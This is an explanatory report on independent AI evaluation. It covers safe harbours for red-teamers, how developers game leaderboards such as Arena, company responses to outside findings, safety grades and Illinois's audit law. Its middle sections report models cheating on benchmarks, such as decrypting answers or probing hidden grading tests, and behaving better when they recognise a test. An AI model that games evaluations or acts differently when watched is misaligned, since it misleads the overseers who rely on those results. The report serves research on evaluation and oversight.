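OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the organisations that opposed its restructuring. He described the requests as a normal part of litigation. This reasonably explains why OpenAI asked Encode whether Musk had paid for its brief, but it does less to explain why OpenAI demanded messages about a state bill, or the names of every donor to a group that had not joined the case. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee,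 said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

OpenAI did not sue these groups or target them for testing its models. But a subpoena can still harm a small organisation, which may have to hire a lawyer and search years of messages. Some donors may also stop giving if they expect a developer to find out their names. An evaluator can reduce this risk by setting money aside for legal costs and keeping its testing records separate from its campaign work, but it cannot legally destroy records to avoid handing them over.

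### A safe harbour for testers

Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models, as long as they act in good faith, respect other users' privacy and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this research. To stop companies from protecting only friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could approve testers in advance, or researchers could appeal against a ban.

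Suppose a researcher poses as a teenager and gets around ChatGPT's refusals. The legal promise would stop OpenAI from suing over the breach of its terms. It would also make a prosecution for unauthorised access much harder, because the company would in effect have authorised the test. The technical promise would let the researcher return a month later to check whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. But if the rules required testers to tell OpenAI before publishing, a campaign group that went straight to the press might lose both protections.

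Neither promise would give the researcher access to unreleased models or prevent a company from suing over false statements about its product. Both would bind only the developer, so they would not have stopped the government from trying to deport Ahmed. A developer also cannot authorise a crime, such as generating sexual images of children to see whether an image model will produce them. Only legislators can make an exception for that kind of test.

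Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. Several, including Anthropic, promise not to take legal action against people who report security holes under their disclosure rules. In 2024, after seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal promise to academic research on model safety. That wording may not cover a campaign group or a journalist, and a promise not to sue does not prevent a developer from closing the tester's account. Later that year, speakers at the workshop that Stanford HAI described were still calling for legal and technical protections.

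The main worry about a safe harbour is that people who want dangerous information would pretend to be testers. A promise not to sue would help them very little, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to be deterred by the risk of a lawsuit over terms of service, and would lose the protection by misusing the answers. Protecting testers' accounts from being blocked is riskier, because a company often has to decide within minutes whether to block someone who keeps asking about explosives, long before it can establish the person's motives.

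Approving testers in advance would reduce that risk, but it would favour universities over small groups and show the developer which accounts to treat differently. If testers could instead appeal after a ban, they could remain anonymous until the developer blocked them. The developer could also block a suspicious user immediately, as long as someone independent could soon restore a genuine tester's account.

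## How developers and models game AI benchmarks

A tester whose account is safe can still get a misleading result if the developer has prepared its model for the test. Some models also cheat on tests without their developers wanting them to, or behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

### How a model gets its score

A model that solves 400 of the 500 maths problems in a benchmark typically scores 80%. The score also depends on how the tester worded the instructions, how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use, and readers seldom learn all of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of scores lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a result.

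Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is the best-known head-to-head leaderboard. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena uses these votes to score each model, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the votes, ignoring ties, and one 10 points ahead about 51%. The scores account for the strength of each model's opponents, so Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

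Visitors submit new requests every day, which makes Arena harder to memorise than a fixed benchmark. But they vote for the answer they prefer, and may not check whether it is correct.

### Training on the test

A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can repeat the answers without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Developers often include this material by accident, because they train models on text from the web, where benchmark answers appear in academic papers and blog posts.

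Developers can also train on material that resembles the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests graded by an AI, so the result is not evidence of how people would vote. ArenaHard's rankings normally agree closely with Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%, but they might not for a model trained specifically for one of them. The experiment shows that a developer can prepare a model for the kind of requests Arena receives, but not how many points this would add on the leaderboard itself.

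### Llama 4 and the voters' taste

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, immediately took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But voters had seen a version labelled "experimental", which Meta had not released to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version gave longer, more engaging answers, and that users noticed the public one lacked its expressive style and emoji.

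LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes so people could compare the answers themselves. It said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Meta later acknowledged this, and The Decoder reports that the ordinary Maverick did much worse when it entered the leaderboard.

Meta had in effect supplied a special sample. Consumer Reports prevents this by buying the products it tests in shops. The label "experimental" was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that the second-ranked model was unavailable to them.

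### The best of many attempts

A developer can also gain points by luck if it enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Every Arena score contains some random error, because a different group of visitors would have voted slightly differently. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, the highest score will almost certainly overstate that variant's quality.

Suppose every variant deserves exactly 1,200 points, and the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is 10 points. This corresponds to a 95% margin of about ±20, which is realistic for a model with a modest number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best scores are:

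| Variants tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

The first few extra variants help most. The gain is also proportional to the random error, so four times as many votes for each variant would halve both the error and the gain.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that can discard the lower score can exploit this noise.

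### What The Leaderboard Illusion found

Singh and colleagues combined data on about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. They found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once.

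The large companies also got more data to learn from. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. One reason was that Arena showed some developers' models to visitors far more often. Arena had also quietly almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

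Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and worked with academics from Stanford, Princeton and other universities, but Cohere still had an interest in showing that the ranking favoured its larger rivals.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied having a secret policy. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the leaderboard, had published rules in March 2024 that let developers test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. LMArena said every developer could enter as many variants as LMArena's system could handle, but promised to state this explicitly in future. Readers of the rankings still could not tell that one company's score was the best of 27 and another's was its only attempt.

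LMArena also thought the researchers had greatly exaggerated the benefit. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, which matches the method in the table if the standard error is about 5 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures are hard to reconcile. A 100-point gain from 10 equally good variants would require a standard error of about 65 points, far more than the votes produce.

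Gains can be larger if the variants really differ in how much visitors like them. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, and it is good for a developer that wants to please Arena's visitors. But a model chosen this way may be no better at anything else.

After the dispute, LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until people had cast 2,000 new votes. Under the 30 April version of the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a previously private model's score is preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes. The rules also directly address what Meta did by requiring a developer that gets its model listed before public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model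 if it differs.

Fresh votes also remove most of the benefit of luck, because being lucky in one round of voting doesn't make a variant more likely to be lucky in the next. But developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Arena has not adopted the researchers' proposals to publish every score and limit each developer to about three private variants at a time.

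Arena has become a large business that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Public voting makes it harder for Arena to sell a better rank, but Arena also decides how many variants a customer may test and how strictly to enforce its rules.

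### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research nonprofit Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models at the time solved less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the first time.

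Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained about this on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on them.

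There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. But a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model, much as developers can with Arena. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove cheating, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computing power.

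Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much better on the other problems than on those 50, Epoch would have reason to suspect that OpenAI had used the solutions. However, OpenAI could still read the 50 questions and pay mathematicians to solve them.

### Models that cheat

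Developers want models that can search the web and run programs, but a model can also use these abilities to find the answers to a test. The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which Claude worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

METR had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's overall result depended heavily on how METR treated its cheating attempts.

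Developers usually train models by rewarding good results, and a model that gets a good result through a shortcut receives the same reward. Training can therefore encourage cheating even if the developer is trying to prevent it.

### A defeat device that nobody designed

Cheating mostly distorts measurements of what a model can do. Evaluation awareness can also distort measurements of how safely it behaves, much as Volkswagen's defeat device distorted its emissions results.

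Models can learn what AI tests look like from their training data, which includes published papers about those tests. Test scenarios also tend to have giveaways, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to do something wrong. If a developer rewards good behaviour mainly in scenarios like these, the model may learn to behave well only when a situation looks artificial. The developer may not notice, because the test results will look good.

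*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card. The researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity that had become stronger during the training meant to make it behave well. Some of these patterns were associated with fake or suspicious content, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing internal activity can have side effects, but the result suggests that the model was behaving well partly because it recognised the test.

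### Measurements from late 2026

Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that reports these figures, criticises Anthropic for saying very little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audits make Mythos look safer or more dangerous than it is.

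*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With this statement, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and its author calls the findings very tentative.

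Reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat, such as Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, call for caution. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the scenarios that peralice's group had built to tempt it, but when the group gave it an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it exploited them.

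OpenAI found that tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and misstating the test's purpose made them worse.

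The sentence in the Fable 5.2 experiment also told the model what the benchmark measured, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Both fit the idea that a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than whether it knows it is being tested. For example, a model that thinks a safety test measures how quickly it finishes the job may ignore a warning it would normally respect.

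### Hidden and changing questions

Keeping questions secret makes it harder to train on the answers, and replacing them regularly limits the damage from a leak. But if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question the tester sends, so the questions may not stay secret after they are used. Singh and colleagues point out that companies connected to Arena in this way can collect all the requests sent to their models.

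Keeping benchmark questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking for flawed questions and wrong official answers. Changing the questions makes scores harder to compare from year to year, and the new questions can still look like a test to a model.

Hidden questions may not make scores more representative. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which developers could not see how a benchmark weighted different abilities. Hiding the weights narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. The simulation offers hypotheses, not evidence about real companies, but it illustrates that secrecy won't fix a test that measures the wrong abilities.

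### Tests on real use

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by using real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes conversations people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue from the same point. Because real people wrote the prompts, they contain fewer signs of a test. But old conversations may miss new uses, because people ask a more capable model to do different things.

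This method also gives the developer an advantage over outside evaluators. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally can't get the conversations because they are private. A developer could let an embedded evaluator run the test on its premises, but someone with an ordinary account could not repeat it.

Evaluators can test models on their own work instead of on benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that benchmarks miss, but a model that does badly at Epoch's research might still do well at other work, such as hospital paperwork.

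### Publishing every attempt

If Arena published the scores of all private variants, readers could see whether a high score was one of 27 attempts and discount it. Developers would also have less reason to enter many near-identical versions. They might object that this would reveal unreleased products, but Arena could publish the number of variants and their scores without describing the models.

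The rule would cover only what developers submit. A large company could pay its own panel of judges to compare 50 variants, then submit only the winner. That would cost more than using Arena's unpaid visitors, so the rule would still discourage some gaming, but it would favour companies that can afford a panel. Disclosure also wouldn't show whether a developer had trained on the test.

### Comparing tested and untested behaviour

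An evaluator can check for evaluation awareness by giving a model the same task with and without a statement that it is a test, as peralice did. This is easy to do, but a model that recognises the task as a test either way will behave the same in both cases, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that awareness makes no difference.

Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids that problem if the real tasks are similar enough to the test tasks. OpenAI says it has begun to track the gap between the two. A third method is to suppress the model's internal signs of awareness and see whether its behaviour gets worse, although researchers can't be sure they have found all the signs.

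An uninvited tester can run only the first of these checks on a closed model. The second needs records of real use and the third needs access to the model's internal activity, and the developer controls both.

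## What companies did after outside findings and grades

A sound test can still change nothing if the developer ignores the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, counts how often companies publicly respond to outside evaluations. Harvard's Belfer Center published it on 18 November 2026. Other researchers regularly grade whole companies, and their scores give a rough idea of whether companies improve after a bad grade.

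### From 1,120 findings to 25 public responses

Casper's team collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Not every finding calls for a response, since the result may be good or may concern language models in general rather than a fault that a particular company could fix.

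The team therefore kept only test results that reflected badly on an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard. It decided what counted as a hazard using the developers' own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers companies will look for and what they will do about them. This left 211 findings, of which 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly connect it to the finding.

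| Stage | Findings | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 | |
| Adverse test results that may pose a hazard | 211 | 19% |
| Results that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Results with a specific, documented response | 25 | 14% |

For the other 154 findings, or 86%, the team found no such response.

This result is harder for companies to dismiss because each finding concerned a kind of danger that developers had said in their frameworks they would watch for. But the frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The filter probably removed many findings about everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving a teenager a dangerous diet, so the 86% may not apply to those findings.

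The definition of a response is strict. Tesla's brake update, for which Elon Musk thanked Consumer Reports, would have met it. Meta said it had taken immediate steps after its chatbot helped researchers plan violence, but that statement would probably not have qualified because Meta did not say what the steps were.

The team also documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. An official can cite a finding in a consultation or a guidance document without requiring companies to act. Policy uptake was slightly more common than company responses, perhaps partly because officials usually cite their evidence, while companies often don't explain why they changed a product.

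### Fixes that leave no public record

Companies may fix a fault without announcing it for several reasons. Crediting an outside tester amounts to admitting the product was faulty, and someone suing the company could quote that admission in court. A detailed description of a new safeguard may also help people get around it. The developer may also fix the fault during routine retraining, along with hundreds of others, without recording which outside report prompted which change.

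Brundage and colleagues note that companies fix some faults before release. Casper's method records no response if public documents don't connect the fix to the finding. If a contract kept the finding confidential, the method misses both the fault and whatever the company did about it. The missing cases could include many faults that companies fixed without publicity, but companies that can block a report can also hide findings they ignored.

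The true response rate could therefore be far higher than 14%. If companies had fixed half of the remaining 154 faults without announcing it, they would have responded to 57% of the 179 findings. The most recent findings were also about three months old when the study appeared, and a developer may need longer to retrain a model. A breakdown by year would show whether companies had responded to more of the older findings.

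But the study's count includes documented responses whether or not anyone repeated the original test, so some of the 25 may have achieved as little as Volkswagen's recall.

The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. The counts support this, but they don't show that developers ignored 154 dangers. Casper is also a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more rigorous outside assessment, so the result fits a position he already held. The counts also depend on judgments about which risks are significant and which responses are proportionate, and a second team might judge these differently.

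Even if companies did quietly fix most of the faults, the careful ones would get no credit and the careless ones would escape blame.

### How to find the silent fixes

The simplest check would be to rerun the original tests for a random 50 of the 154 findings on the companies' current models. If 40 of the faults remained, silent fixes would have to be rare, but if 40 had disappeared, the 86% figure would greatly overstate how often faults persist.

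Retesting would not show whether a report led to a fix, because a newer model may lack the flaw for unrelated reasons. An experiment could estimate how many fixes the reports caused. Suppose an evaluator finds 100 minor flaws, reports a random 50 to the developer immediately and withholds the rest for three months. If 30 of the reported flaws and 20 of the others have gone by then, the reports probably led to about ten of the fixes, and ordinary updates explain the rest. This design suits only minor flaws, because delaying a report of a serious danger would be irresponsible.

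Developers' internal records would be more direct evidence, because they may show when staff learned of a finding, who worked on it and what they changed. An embedded evaluator could check a sample of these records and publish only the totals, which would reveal little about the safeguards.

Some companies may never have learned of the findings about them. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that many researchers don't report flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They summarise a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report form, rewards for reporting flaws, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to all the companies affected. If the centre also recorded when each company received a report, what the company did and whether a retest succeeded, researchers would no longer have to infer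 companies' responses from public documents.

### Three rounds of Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to a before-and-after test of grading. A team from Stanford and other universities scores companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which people build other products. Scores are out of 100 and depend on how much each company discloses. One of the original questions was whether a company discloses the wages of the people who label its training data. A company that pays badly still gets the point if it discloses the wages, so the index measures openness and reveals little about safety.

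| Round | Companies | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 indicators, with reports submitted by companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators and some new companies |

In the first round of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies scored between 12 and 54. The project's leader, Rishi Bommasani, said he hoped the comparison would motivate them to become more transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

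Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues repeated the exercise six months later, and the average score rose by 21 points. This time they asked developers to report on each indicator, and the reports could include information that had not been public. On average, each developer disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 indicators. Being scored therefore led companies to publish more, which is the best evidence that grades can change what they do.

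The rise still overstates the change in companies' ordinary behaviour. Some of the rise probably came from companies pointing to public documents that the researchers missed in the first round. Developers willing to fill in a long report may also be more open than others. Companies disclosed most of the new information because someone asked for it, so they would not necessarily keep it up to date after the researchers finished.

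The fall in 2025 is even harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on data acquisition, model use and the monitoring of that use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that this was the first round to change the indicators.

The new companies explain only part of the fall. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups, with average scores of about 75, 35 and 15. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI had all scored 15, the other ten companies would still have averaged only about 48, ten points below the 2024 average. New indicators could lower every company's score, but Meta's fell 29 points, from 60 to 31, while the average fell 18, so Meta probably became less open as well. The researchers could largely separate these causes by scoring the 2025 disclosures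 against the 2024 indicators.

Companies' customers may affect their transparency more than the index does. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that the four of 13 companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. The gap was widest for the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power, where these four earned around five times as many points on average. A bank that buys a model may insist on knowing where the training data came from, while someone using a free chatbot is unlikely to ask.

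Another possible reason for the gap is that IBM, which had the highest score, sells to businesses but does not compete for the most capable model, so it may have fewer secrets worth keeping. Under either explanation, the index was not the main influence. Stanford HAI takes a similar view, that openness depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it and less on industry-wide incentives.

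### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on more than disclosure. Its 37 indicators span six areas, including tests for dangerous abilities, harm that products have already caused, and plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. The institute collects public evidence and sends companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then grade each company from A to F in each area, and the institute averages their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

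| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

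Of the eight companies graded twice, one received a higher grade the second time and four received lower ones. Some of these changes are small. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Adding these could also have changed some grades.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute credits the company with a more detailed safety framework and rewards for people who report faults that could contribute to a catastrophe. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

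Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to unilaterally pause development if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have a durable replacement. The retreat may be the most important change, but the letter grades don't reflect it. Anthropic kept its C+, Google DeepMind kept its C and Meta's grade rose. An overall grade can stay the same or even improve when a company withdraws one of its most important commitments, because work in other areas makes up for it.

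Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support slowing or pausing development if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. This is a much weaker promise because it doesn't require any company to stop before its competitors do.

### What companies can object to in the grades

The institute campaigns on AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect its own positions. On one, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute itself organised. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could take the risks seriously and still lose credit because it rejects a ban.

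The military indicator raises a similar problem. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", although the company had given up a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Someone who thinks AI companies should help defend democracies might see the same record as a strength.

One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. There is no evidence that this affected her grades, but readers cannot check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, which lets them use their expertise but leaves companies unsure how much a given improvement would raise their grades.

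Companies can't reasonably object to every indicator, because many cover practices that the companies have publicly promised or that their competitors already follow, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy.

### Scores for safety frameworks

In December 2025, another group of researchers scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. Their 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

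AI companies have had a few years to develop these documents, compared with decades for airlines, so low scores are partly to be expected. But the researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of each of its peers, all of which are already described in published documents.

The frameworks' main weakness was vagueness. A company might promise to add safeguards if a model gives "significant" help to someone making a weapon. An outsider could never show that the company had broken this promise, because the company decides what is significant. If the framework set the limit at doubling a novice's success rate in a specified test, an evaluator could run the test and check whether the promise required the company to add safeguards.

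By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks, although some still lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching. Companies subject to those laws would probably have revised their frameworks even without being graded.

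### Do grades change what companies do?

Grades have clearly brought out some information. Companies made new disclosures in Stanford's 2024 round, and OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers received both early and near-final versions of its o3 model. Early access matters because testers who see only the final version have little time to influence it. OpenAI had already reported some of the testers' findings in its system card, so its survey answer added detail to a partly public account.

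A grade can also reward a company for going first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2025) credited OpenAI as the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. A competitor could match that within weeks with almost no effort. A year later, the institute was still urging Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish theirs. A published policy is also easier to grade than the way a company treats its staff. Meta's policy earned reasonable marks, but the reviewers thought the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta.

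Companies want outsiders to trust them, and OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for inviting outside experts to test its models. Journalists can report a grade such as a C+ far more easily than a long technical assessment. But there is little evidence that companies have lost customers because of bad grades, perhaps because the grades, unlike crash-test ratings, don't apply to particular products.

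The overall trend also counts against a strong effect. Anthropic had the best grade in summer 2025, a C+. It ranked first with a C+ again in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and in the July 2026 edition. The reviewers may have become stricter as models became more dangerous, so the unchanged grade could hide some improvement. But stricter grading would not explain the abandoned pledges.

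The companies that most need to improve are also the least likely to cooperate. The four that did not answer the institute's questionnaire in 2026 got the four lowest scores. Not answering may have lowered their scores a little, because taking part counts towards the grade and answers can fill gaps in the public evidence. But it can hardly have been decisive, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not. More likely, companies that expect a bad grade see little point in helping their critics.

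Pressure from other companies may work better than pressure from a grader. When researchers scored companies on eight voluntary safety commitments made to the White House, the six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which was not a member, scored lowest, at 13%. Membership may not have caused the difference, because companies with large safety teams are more likely to join. Competitors can also weaken one another's commitments, as they did when companies made their promises to pause conditional on what others did.

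The evidence is consistent with outside findings and grades having a limited effect on companies. Stanford's index gave points for disclosing specific facts, so a company could earn a point by publishing a paragraph. A company that paused development might lose its lead over competitors, and a better grade would do little to make up for that. Graders are therefore more likely to succeed when they request specific changes that are easy to make, although easy changes may do little for safety.

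Some of the institute's latest recommendations are more demanding but still easy to check. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a new model internally before staff use it widely. Outsiders could check the first change by reading OpenAI's published framework. Checking the second would require internal dates, which an embedded evaluator could confirm.

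## Laws that provide for outside audits of AI developers

The four companies that ignored the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire risked only a bad grade. Illinois is the first American state to require large developers to get an outside audit, and from 2028 it will be able to fine those that don't. California and Connecticut have given outside evaluators official recognition but don't require any developer to use them.

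### The Illinois audit requirement

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

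Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses its auditor each year and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. This is still an issuer-pays arrangement, like Gujarat's old system, and the Act doesn't limit how many consecutive years a developer can keep the same auditor.

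The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer follows its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. A developer with a loosely worded framework will pass more easily than one that commits to numerical limits, so the audit could give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

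Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This requirement is stricter than the terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report, which allowed some unmarked redactions.

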